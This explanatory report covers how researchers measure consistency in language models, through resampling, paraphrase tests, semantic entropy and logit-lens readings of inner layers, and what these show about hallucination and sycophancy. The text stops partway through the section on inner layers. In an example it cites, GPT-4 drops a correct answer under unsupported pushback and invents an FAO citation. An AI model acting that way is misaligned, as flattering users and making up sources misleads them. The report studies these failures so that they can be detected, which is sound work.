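# Internal consistency and self-consistency in language models: how they are measured and what they show about hallucination and sycophancy

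## What consistency, hallucination and sycophancy mean for a language model

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models further trained to hold a conversation. Their answers are fluent whether or not they are right, so the wrong ones are hard to spot. A *hallucination* is a fluent but false or unsupported statement by a model. *Sycophancy* is a model's shift towards what the user believes or wants when the user has given no good reason for it.

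A tester can check whether a model's answers agree with one another without knowing which answer is right. The model's *self-consistency* is the degree to which its answer stays the same when the tester repeats or rewords a question. A tester who can look inside the model can also measure its *internal consistency*, the degree to which predictions from its inner layers match its final answer. Researchers use both terms in other senses too, so anyone comparing two studies has to check what each one measured.

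### How a model arrives at an answer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) includes a question about which country was the largest producer of rice in 2020. The right answer is China.

The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step then works on each list separately. A token's list after a given layer is called a *hidden state*. After the top layer, a final operation converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next. For example, "China" might get 0.80, "India" 0.15, and all other tokens together 0.05. (These figures and the later ones about rice are only illustrative.)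 The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Any randomness comes from how the program picks each token. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable token, and the answer is China. Under sampling it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so India comes up about 15 times in 100. A setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less likely. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, even though the instructions were identical. A single sampled answer therefore reveals little about the other answers the model could give.

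Researchers can also examine a model's hidden states. These have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply the model's last operation to an inner layer and see which answer scores highest there. This method is called the *logit lens*. Another option is a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as truth, from the hidden states. Both methods require access to the model's internals, not just the text of its answers.

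### Hallucination and sycophancy in the rice question

If the model answers India when asked the question without any hint, that is a hallucination, and the answer alone doesn't reveal the error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Each reply is a plausible date, but because the three differ, even a reader who has never heard of Kalai can tell that at least two must be false.

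Definitions of hallucination vary. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, separates failures of factuality, where the output conflicts with the world or invents things, from failures of faithfulness, where it departs from the prompt, the supplied context or logic. An output can be factual but unfaithful. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but when asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the passage. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect a narrower category, "confabulations", which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They distinguish these from errors that a model makes every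 time because its training data were wrong. However, their experiments follow the common practice of scoring the method on whether an answer is incorrect, whatever the cause, so the answers a study counts as hallucinations may not all fit its definition.

Sharma and colleagues give an example of sycophancy in which GPT-4 first answers the rice question correctly. The user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" without offering any evidence. The model apologises and changes its answer to India, citing data from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. The claim about the FAO is false, so the same sentence can be both sycophantic and a hallucination.

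The pressure may also come before the model has answered. A *user cue* is a sentence that reveals what the user believes or prefers, such as "I think the answer is India, but I'm really not sure". If the model then answers "India", that exchange alone doesn't show whether it would have given the same answer without the cue. To find out, the tester needs to ask the same question without the cue. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that each response may look coherent by itself, and that the dependence on the user appears only across several interactions. Even a visible reversal like GPT-4's needs a comparison, because a model that samples its answers might have switched from China to India when asked again, even if nobody had objected.

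The meaning of "sycophancy" has also changed. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the term from Ajeya Cotra's 2021 warning about systems that please people in the short term to the now popular definition by Sharma and colleagues, in which a response matches the user's beliefs at the expense of truth. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower case, in which a model changes a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that other researchers count support for a user's politics or for their side in a personal quarrel. In those cases, the tester may have no correct answer to compare the response with.

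Under the definition given at the start, a sycophantic answer can be correct. A model that changes its answer from India to China merely because the user likes China has been sycophantic, even if China is the right answer. The definition does require that the user gave no good reason for the change. If the user had pasted in a table of harvest figures, changing the answer might have been the right response, and Sharma and colleagues concede that how far a model should defer is a nuanced question. Yao and colleagues distinguish how far a claim moves the answer from how firmly the model held that answer beforehand. *Firmness* is the lead of the model's own answer over a rival before any cue. A lead of 0.80 to 0.15 should survive a push that would overturn a lead of 0.48 to 0.45.

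### Self-consistency, invariance and internal consistency

Self-consistency comes in two forms. A tester measures *resampling consistency* by asking the identical question several times with random sampling. For example, ten runs of the rice question might give China eight times and India twice. *Paraphrase consistency* compares answers to different wordings, such as "Who grew the most rice in 2020?" *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between sampling outputs and varying inputs. A model can do well on one form and badly on the other, for example by answering China ten times out of ten to one wording and India ten times out of ten to another. In both forms, answers count as the same if they have the same meaning, so "China" and "It was China" agree. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature may inflate inconsistency,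 because it makes the model produce tokens it would normally avoid. Consistency figures are therefore hard to interpret without the sampling settings.

Behind these measures stands the idea of *invariance*, the requirement that an answer stay the same when an irrelevant feature of the question changes. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, already defined consistency this way, for changes that preserve meaning. Pres and colleagues write it as

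f(g(x)) = f(x)

where x is the question, g is a change to it and f gives the model's answer. If g rewords the rice question, the equation demands paraphrase consistency. If g adds "I think the answer is India", it demands that the model not be sycophantic. The two tests thus have the same form and differ in what the tester changes. With random sampling the equation can fail even when g changes nothing, which is why resampling consistency is the natural baseline for any other comparison.

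Resampling alone can therefore miss sycophancy completely. With the cue in the prompt, a model might answer India in all ten runs. Its resampling consistency for that prompt would be perfect, and the shift would be visible only by comparing those answers with the ones it gives without the cue.

Researchers also have to decide which features of a question are irrelevant. Replacing "producer" with "importer" changes the question, so the answer may change too. Some changes should alter the answer in a predictable way. For example, a model that says yes to "Was China the largest producer?" should say no to "Was some other country the largest?" Pres and colleagues call such a matched change equivariance. User cues are harder to classify because a person's opinion can be weak evidence. Yao and colleagues vary who makes the claim and how reliable that source is said to be. This seems sensible, since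 an expert's word could reasonably sway an unsure model more than a stranger's.

Internal consistency is the degree to which the answer readable from a model's inner layers matches the answer it outputs. For example, if the answer read from most inner layers is China, internal consistency is high when the model outputs China and low when it outputs India. Measuring it doesn't require sampling a second answer or rewording the question.

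### Where the names clash

"Self-consistency" entered the field as the name of a technique. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted models to reason step by step, sampled many lines of reasoning for each problem and took a majority vote over the final answers. With 40 samples per problem, the vote raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These figures measure how often the final answer was correct, not how often the samples agreed. The technique and the property of self-consistency share an assumption, which Wang and colleagues state as a hypothesis: correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do.

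Later papers use "self-consistency" for a measured property, but they don't all measure the same one. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses it for the share of agreeing pairs among five runs of one prompt, which is resampling consistency. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses it for how often a model's use of a concept when generating text agrees with its use of that concept when evaluating text. Pres and colleagues use it for almost any required relation between outputs, including a match between a model's behaviour and its own description of that behaviour. From here on, this report uses "self-consistency" for the measured agreement between a model's answers to repeated or reworded questions, and "majority voting" for Wang and colleagues' technique.

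"Internal consistency" has a shorter and more tangled history. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, used it for agreement between layers: they read an answer from each inner layer with the logit lens and counted how often it matched the final one. In the same year Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, a survey, made it an umbrella term for agreement within any of three levels:

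- The response level concerns whole answers in text, which may differ between samples.
- The decoding level concerns the tokens that different selection methods, such as greedy decoding and sampling, would choose.
- The latent level concerns the model's internal activity, for instance the answers that individual attention heads (the parallel units of an attention step) point to.

Liang and colleagues illustrated the levels by asking Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to count the full stops in a short string of punctuation. Five sampled responses gave 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and five decoding methods gave 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4. For the latent level, they switched off all but one of the attention heads in a chosen layer and noted the most probable token. Six readings, ordered from low layers to high, gave 0, 0, 5, 4, 4 and 4. They describe an hourglass pattern in which answers scatter in the low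 layers, converge towards the moment of choosing a token, and spread again as the model writes out its reasoning. This evidence is suggestive but rests on one question and a handful of readings, and switching off attention heads is quite different from changing the decoding method.

Under this scheme, agreement among sampled responses is a kind of internal consistency. In this report it is called resampling consistency, and "internal consistency" means a match between inner layers and the output, as Xie and colleagues use it. Novikova and colleagues use the phrase in a third, everyday sense when they note that a model may be "internally consistent but factually incorrect", meaning only that it doesn't contradict itself.

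### Judging a detector: AUROC and calibration

Any of these measures can serve as an error detector if low consistency is treated as grounds for suspicion. Such detectors are usually judged by their *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Suppose two wrong answers get suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. A value below 0.5 means that errors tend to get lower suspicion scores than correct answers.

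*Calibration* is how closely confidence figures match how often the answers are right. Of the answers to which a well-calibrated model assigns 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. A detector may do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Halving every confidence figure ruins good calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors. The literature isn't strict about this distinction. The formal condition that Xie and colleagues set for calibration requires only that likelier answers get higher scores, which concerns order and is closer to what AUROC tests. If eight out of ten sampled answers are China, only a comparison with correct answers can show whether it is justified to read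 that as 80% confidence.

### Why a consistent answer can still be false

The rice question has one right answer, so if one sample gives China and another gives India, at least one of them is wrong. This holds only when the answers really conflict. "1998" and "1 October 1998" differ, but both can be right. If all ten samples give India, their agreement doesn't show that the answer is right, because a model can reproduce an error as reliably as a fact, and its inner layers can agree on the error too. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, use the term *self-consistent error* for a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample.

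In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three models made such errors when choosing genes from experimental data by a statistical threshold. When a query was repeated, a model typically chose the same genes, but some of these selections shared no genes with the selection made by a standard statistical program.

Liang and colleagues nevertheless propose that consistency is "(almost) correctness". They reason that training text contains far more truth than falsehood, so making a model more consistent will strengthen more right answers than wrong ones. They accept that it will strengthen some wrong answers too, and they don't expect the benefit on tasks beyond what the training text prepared the model for. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested a separate question, whether a model's more consistent answers are also more accurate. The correlation between agreement among samples and correctness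 of the majority answer was positive in all twelve cases examined but never exceeded 0.6, so accepting every answer with high agreement would still let many wrong ones through.

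## Measuring whether answers stay stable across samples and paraphrases

To measure consistency, a tester decides what may vary, produces the variants, checks that they keep the question's meaning, collects the answers, groups those with the same meaning and computes a score from the groups. Testers who make different choices at these steps can get different scores for the same model.

### Choosing what may vary

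Resampling takes less work than paraphrasing, because nobody has to write new questions or check that they mean the same thing as the original. A paraphrase that changes the meaning can also make a stable model look unstable.

Questions used to measure stability should have one right answer. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, built a set of 131 questions with several right answers, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven. A model that names the Moonlight Sonata once and the Fifth Symphony the next time hasn't contradicted itself, but the two answers would count as disagreement under the usual scores.

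For resampling, the tester has to set a temperature and a number of samples. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question at temperature 1, plus one at temperature 0.1, which they took as the model's best answer and graded for correctness. The sampling program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the rice example, China is about five times as likely as India at temperature 1 and about 28 times as likely at 0.5, so the same model looks much more consistent at the lower temperature.

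Ten samples also give only a rough estimate for any single question. If six of them give China, the true chance of that answer could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. That may be precise enough when the results are averaged over a thousand questions.

To test whether answers stay stable across paraphrases, a tester can take one greedy answer per wording or several sampled ones. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used greedy decoding in *Same Question, Different Answers* so that they could attribute any change in the answer to the wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models decide in dilemmas, asked each paraphrase four times.

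A tester who samples answers to paraphrases also has to resample the original wording as a baseline. Suppose a model answers "China" with probability 0.8 and "India" with probability 0.2, however the question is worded. Two answers then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, whether they come from the same wording or different ones. Without the baseline, 68% could look like poor paraphrase consistency, even though the wording made no difference.

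### Producing the wordings and checking their meaning

Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each question. Each request came with a hint, such as to reorder the clauses or to adopt a formal, casual or confident tone. They then filtered the results in three ways:

- They dropped any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, measured against the shorter of the two texts.
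- They asked GPT-4.1-mini whether the two questions were interchangeable.
- They ran a separate model that detects *entailment*, which holds when the truth of one text guarantees the truth of another. A paraphrase stayed in only if the model found entailment in both directions with a score of at least 0.75.

Five people then judged about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

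One weakness is that the same model wrote and judged the paraphrases, so it may have missed its own mistakes. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* instead used two judges, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, neither of which saw the other's verdict. Each judged separately whether a paraphrase kept the meaning, kept the task's constraints, read as natural English and changed the wording substantially. A single rejection removed the paraphrase, with no attempt to repair it. This discards more paraphrases, but it prevents testers from adjusting them until they give a convenient result.

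Only the wording of the question should change, while the instructions around it, the model's settings and the grading rules stay the same. Each wording also needs a fresh conversation, because the model may repeat its previous answer if that answer is still in the context.

### Deciding which answers are the same

The simplest test of whether two answers agree is exact match. It takes almost no compute and works for multiple-choice letters. Numbers need to be normalised first, so that 0.25 and 1/4 count as equal. Exact match fails for free text, where "China" and "It was China" would count as a disagreement.

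Farquhar and colleagues group answers by mutual entailment, meaning that two answers belong together if each entails the other. The check has to include the question, because "Paris" entails nothing by itself, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris." Ten answers form 45 pairs, so checking every pair in both directions takes 90 calls to the entailment model. To save calls, they compare each new answer with just one member of each existing group.

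A general language model can also group answers by meaning. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, gave a model all the answers at once and asked it to group those with the same clinical meaning. The prompt defined this to include answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, so two different penicillins would count as one answer. That may suit some clinical questions but be too coarse for others, and the paper acknowledges that several groupings can be valid. Testers should therefore decide how finely to group answers before seeing any results.

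The third option is to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and group answers whose embeddings are close together. McCabe and colleagues compared all three methods with a human annotator's groups. On questions where the answers had more than one meaning, the entailment model matched the annotator on 85% of pairs, and a language model did so on 84%. Embeddings matched on 66% to 82%, depending on the method and on how close two answers had to be to count as the same. Because embeddings measure similarity, they can group answers that contradict each other, such as "born in 1961" and "born in 1962".

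### Computing the score

Suppose n answers fall into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, and let pᵢ = nᵢ/n be the share of group i. The three common scores are:

majority share = the largest pᵢ

pairwise agreement = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If ten sampled answers split into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the majority share is 0.6. The group of six contains 15 agreeing pairs, the group of three contains 3, and the single answer contributes none, so 18 of the 45 possible pairs agree, a pairwise agreement of 0.4. The entropy is 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332, or about 1.30 bits. Entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree and 3.32 bits when they all differ.

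The majority share does not reflect how the minority answers are spread. If the samples split 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the majority share would still be 0.6, but pairwise agreement would drop to 0.33 and entropy would rise to 1.77 bits. Pairwise agreement tends to look low in small sets. When four of five paraphrases get the same answer, the majority share is 0.8, but only 6 of the 10 pairs agree.

Papers also compute these scores in slightly different ways. Faghih and colleagues measure disagreement as 1 − Σ pᵢ², which gives 0.54 for the 6, 3, 1 split, while the share of disagreeing pairs is 0.60, because their formula also pairs each answer with itself. They also divide entropy by the logarithm of the number of paraphrases to make question sets of different sizes comparable. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the entropy of the same split is 0.90.

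*Semantic entropy* applies the entropy formula to meanings and can use the model's own probabilities in place of counts. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). If x is the question, s a possible answer as a string of words and c a meaning, then

P(c|x) = Σ P(s|x), summed over all answers s that mean c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c|x) log P(c|x), summed over all meanings c

Suppose the model gives "China" a probability of 0.5, "It was China" 0.3 and "India" 0.2. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 1.49 bits. The first two mean the same thing, so adding their probabilities gives 0.8 for China and 0.2 for India, with a semantic entropy of 0.72 bits. The difference between the two entropies is uncertainty about phrasing.

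Nobody can list every possible answer, so Farquhar and colleagues use the meanings that turn up in the samples and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. They also average the log-probability over an answer's tokens, because otherwise longer answers would get tiny probabilities. They admit that this step has little theoretical justification. Their discrete version counts the samples in each group instead of using probabilities, so it needs only the text of the answers. It gives the 1.30 bits computed above for the 6, 3, 1 split.

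McCabe and colleagues found that discrete semantic entropy is too low with ten samples because rare meanings are missed. They used the semantic entropy from 100 samples, computed with the model's probabilities, as the best available estimate of the true value. Their correction comes from ecology, where researchers use the number of species seen only once to estimate how many a survey missed. In the 6, 3, 1 split, one of the ten answers had a meaning no other answer shared, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The standard ecological adjustment then raises the entropy from 1.30 to about 1.53 bits. McCabe and colleagues' own variant, which also uses entailment scores between the answers, came closest to the 100-sample value for all five models on all four datasets. A later section covers how well semantic entropy detects hallucinations.

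### ParaRel and the early measurements

Elazar and colleagues set the standard form for paraphrase tests of factual knowledge in 2021 with ParaRel. They designed it for BERT and similar models, which fill in a blank in a sentence. A consistent model should name the same television network for "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" and "Seinfeld premiered on ___".

ParaRel contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's place of birth. Experts assembled them from earlier collections, Wikipedia sentences and their own knowledge of English. When graduate students checked a sample, they accepted 95.5% of the paraphrases. The consistency test used the 31 relations that allow only one right answer, and the models chose from a list of candidates for each relation. The score was the share of paraphrase pairs for which a model gave the same answer.

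BERT-large, one of the best models, gave the same answer to both wordings in 61.1% of pairs. Its accuracy on the original patterns was 48.1%, and it got 29.5% of facts right under every wording. Elazar and colleagues also scored a trivial rule that always gives a relation's most common answer, which was perfectly consistent and 23.1% accurate. Such a baseline would be useful in any consistency test because it shows how high a score can go without knowledge of individual facts.

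Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, tested Meta's LLaMA models on a cleaned-up version of ParaRel. Consistency rose only from 0.67 for the smallest model (7 billion parameters) to 0.71 for the largest (65 billion). Atlas, which looks up passages in Wikipedia, reached 0.74 with 330 million parameters.

Cleaning the ParaRel test revealed several faults. It listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD, a games console, although each fact was supposed to have one answer. Exact matching counted "Glasgow" and "Scotland" as conflicting answers about someone's birthplace. Some patterns produced odd English, such as "died at Edinburgh". These faults affected the scores of every model tested and account for part of the inconsistency that ParaRel measured.

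### How much newer models change with the wording

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, the newest of them from 2025, on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. SimpleQA asks for short, often obscure facts, TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and MATH-500 is harder than the school problems of GSM8K. For factual questions, they labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The results for GPT-4.1 were:

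| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority label across wordings | Original label differs from majority | At least two different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

On SimpleQA, accuracy hardly changed, but the labels changed on about one question in seven. Gains and losses cancelled out, and some answers went from wrong to no answer, which doesn't affect accuracy. The most extreme case was a small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, on TruthfulQA, where accuracy stayed exactly the same while 23.1% of the labels changed. Within the Qwen-3 family, larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more stable on average.

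Faghih and colleagues also compared the share of questions a model got right under every wording with the share it got right under at least one. The second share was sometimes about 30 points above the model's ordinary accuracy. They interpret this as knowledge the model has but doesn't reliably retrieve, reasoning that a lucky guess is very unlikely in free text. That seems right for a question like the capital of France, but it's less convincing when only a few answers are plausible and the model gets eight or nine attempts.

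Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, report much larger effects. They took the questions a model had first answered correctly and counted how many it got wrong after a paraphrase that kept the meaning. On SimpleQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-5 got 9.9% wrong after one paraphrase and 26.0% wrong on at least one of five paraphrases. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 38.1% and 50.3%. These figures are best read as stress-test results rather than typical rates, because Yu and colleagues had trained the paraphrasing model to find wordings that cause errors. On TruthfulQA, training the paraphrasing model this way raised Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate after one paraphrase from 34.0% to 55.1%.

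Changes to the logical form of a question can be harder for models than changes to its wording. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) put 350 logic problems into equivalent or matched forms, for example with double negation or the contrapositive ("if not B, then not A" for "if A, then B"). GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both got 98.9% of the original problems right, but GPT-5.4 was consistent across all forms of a problem in only 86.6% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in only 60.3%. Switching on reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini to 85.4% and left GPT-5.4 at 86.6%. The one purely grammatical change, putting a sentence into the passive voice, was the easiest for most models.

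*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found a similar pattern in four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on their accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of their answers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* tested four models on 262 paraphrased prompts and found no reliable shift in how often they made the kind of choice it was studying. That supports its overall conclusion, but an average can stay the same while individual answers change, as happened with GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA.

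The measurements on factual questions stop at GPT-5, so they don't show how stable the strongest models of late 2026 are. The gap between GPT-5 and the other models in Yu and colleagues' test suggests that stability improves with capability, although it was still clearly below 100%.

### Where the score misleads

Yu and colleagues measured how often different models keep the meaning of a question when they paraphrase it. DeepSeek-V3 did so 96.4% of the time, but the small Qwen2.5-3B only 64.7%, so a tester who used Qwen2.5-3B's paraphrases without filtering them would count many legitimate changes of answer against the tested model. Paraphrases can also be too close to the original, which can make a model look stable simply because the wording barely changed. Qwen3-8B kept the meaning 98.7% of the time, but only 5% of its paraphrases scored as highly diverse, compared with 55% for DeepSeek-V3.

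Bad paraphrases matter more when the tested model is stronger. On GSM8K, people disagreed with Faghih and colleagues' automatic filter on 7.6% of the pairs they checked, while GPT-4.1's original label differed from the majority on 3.1% of problems. Adding GPT-5 as a second judge raised agreement with people to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate then fell to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at about 13% for the much weaker GPT-3.5. The stricter filter also left slightly fewer paraphrases per problem, which may explain some of the drop, but a good part of the instability first measured in the stronger models seems to have come from bad paraphrases.

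*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two errors a judge can make when grouping answers by meaning. It can split answers that mean the same thing, which makes a model look less consistent, or merge answers that differ, which makes it look more consistent. In the 6, 3, 1 example, merging the two smaller groups raises pairwise agreement from 0.40 to 0.47, while splitting the six into four and two lowers it to 0.22. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case in which their method split "1998" from "1 October 1998" and treated the model as uncertain about when a television service had launched.

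A looser rule, under which answers match unless they contradict each other, would fix that case, but the groups would then depend on which answer came first. "Scotland" is compatible with both "Glasgow" and "Edinburgh", which contradict each other, so it could be grouped with either.

Labels can also merge different answers. If a model gives five different wrong numbers to five wordings of a mathematics problem, and the tester records each only as "incorrect", the model looks perfectly consistent. Faghih and colleagues recomputed some of their mathematics scores, counting each wrong number as a separate answer, and found variation that the simpler labels had hidden. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out, however, that answers repeating the same falsehood belong in one group.

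Testers can check for merging by counting how often one group contains both a right and a wrong answer on questions with known answers, a method from *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026). Drawing more samples does not easily make up for a bad judge. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) shows mathematically that the pattern of a judge's errors affects how fast the estimate improves with more samples, even when the tester knows the error rates exactly.

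At temperature zero, a model that gives China a probability of 0.48 and India 0.45 answers China ten times out of ten, and so does a model that gives them 0.80 and 0.15. Repeating a question under greedy decoding therefore doesn't show how close the decision was. Paraphrase tests that use greedy decoding similarly miss any shift that doesn't change the most likely answer. A new wording that shifts the first model slightly can change its answer to India, while one that cuts the second model's lead to 0.55 against 0.40 leaves its answer unchanged. Sampling several answers per wording would show both shifts, but would take several times as much compute.

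Counting refusals as agreement can raise a model's measured stability. In Faghih and colleagues' SimpleQA results, two of the weakest models, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B, look the most stable. The original label differed from the majority on only 2.6% and 1.8% of questions for these models, against 13.9% for GPT-4.1. But on a subset of the same benchmark, they declined to answer 95.3% and 97.2% of the questions, while GPT-4.1 declined 10.6%. Their stability comes almost entirely from saying "I don't know" to every wording. That may be sensible behaviour, but it doesn't show whether their factual answers are stable.

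Refusals can also make a model look less consistent than it is. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) checked an entailment model's groups for 100 questions with ten answers each and found them 94% accurate. Most of the errors were long-winded refusals that the entailment model had put into separate groups, as if they were different answers. Labeling refusals before grouping, reporting how common they are, and computing agreement only among the remaining answers addresses both problems. The number of remaining answers should appear next to the score, because if a model answered only two of ten wordings, its agreement is based on a single pair.

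## Measuring whether a model's inner layers agree with its answer

A model that answers "China" ten times out of ten may still have favoured "India" in most of its layers. The answers alone can't show this, so a tester has to read an answer from each layer, count how many match the output, and interpret the count.

### Reading a layer with the logit lens

Each layer of a model adds an update to the hidden state it receives. If h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ and F_ℓ(h_ℓ) is the next layer's update, then

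h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

A state from halfway up is therefore an unfinished version of the last one. The logit lens treats it as if it were finished:

1. Run the question through the model once and save the last token's hidden state after every layer.
2. Take one of these states and rescale it in the way the model rescales the state from its top layer.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, the table of numbers with which the model turns its last hidden state into a score for every token.
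4. Convert the scores into probabilities and note which of the possible answers has the highest.

In the rice example, the lens might assign India a probability of 0.04 and China 0.03 at layer 12 of a 32-layer model, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. At layer 24, it might assign China 0.55 and India 0.20. The top token therefore changes from India to China between the two layers.

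The logit lens leaves out every update that the later layers would add. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty inside models, describes this as approximating those layers as the identity, an operation that changes nothing. The lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2, the OpenAI model for which it was introduced in 2020, but it works badly on some others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that on two open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top reading in more than half the layers was often just the latest input token. Checking the raw readings before computing any score helps testers avoid mistaking a failure of the lens for a disagreement inside the model.

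### The share of layers that agree

Xie and colleagues turned these readings into a score. For a model with L layers,

internal consistency = (inner layers whose answer matches the final layer's) / (L − 1)

A 32-layer model has 31 inner layers. If 22 of them favour China and the other nine favour India, the score is 22/31, or 0.71, when the model answers China and 9/31, or 0.29, when it answers India.

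A score of 0.71, with 22 of 31 layers matching the output, means less than it seems to because random answers would also match some of the time. They would score 0.5 on average on a true-or-false question and 0.25 on a question with four options. The layers also aren't independent, since each one starts from the state that the previous one produced. The 22 matches may therefore reflect a single answer that formed early and that later layers left unchanged.

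Anyone reproducing the score should also check which states the program counts. Xie and colleagues give two example scores, 0.875 and 0.656, which match 28/32 and 21/32 but no fractions of 31, so their program apparently divided by 32.

Xie and colleagues tested four models from 2023: Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8×7B. They turned four datasets into true-or-false questions. BoolQ's questions are about a short passage, and CoinFlip's are about which way up a coin lies after several people have or haven't flipped it. PrOntoQA and ProofWriter each require three steps of deduction, and PrOntoQA's questions are about invented creatures such as "jompuses". They gave the models a few worked examples and had them reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). They read the layers at the point where the model gives its answer, after it has written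 out its reasoning.

Reasoning paths that led to wrong answers typically had lower internal consistency than those that led to right ones. In one PrOntoQA problem, Mistral-7B was asked whether Polly, a jompus, is amenable. The path with the highest score (0.875) reached the correct answer, that Polly is not amenable. The path with the lowest score (0.656) contained an invented rule, "Jompuses are impuses", and reached the wrong answer.

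Chain-of-thought prompting also lowered the score overall, while giving the model worked examples generally raised it. Writing out the reasoning made answers more accurate despite the lower score, so the score can't be used to choose between prompting methods. Xie and colleagues suggest that middle layers gather the relevant information from the question and the reasoning, but that later layers, which dominate the output, don't fully use it. Their evidence, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, is that attention to the reasoning steps peaks in the middle layers, while the feed-forward components most aligned with the final answer are in later ones.

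### Weighting votes by the score

Xie and colleagues then used the score to improve majority voting. They sampled 40 reasoning paths per question, added up the scores of the paths that reached each answer, and chose the answer with the larger total.

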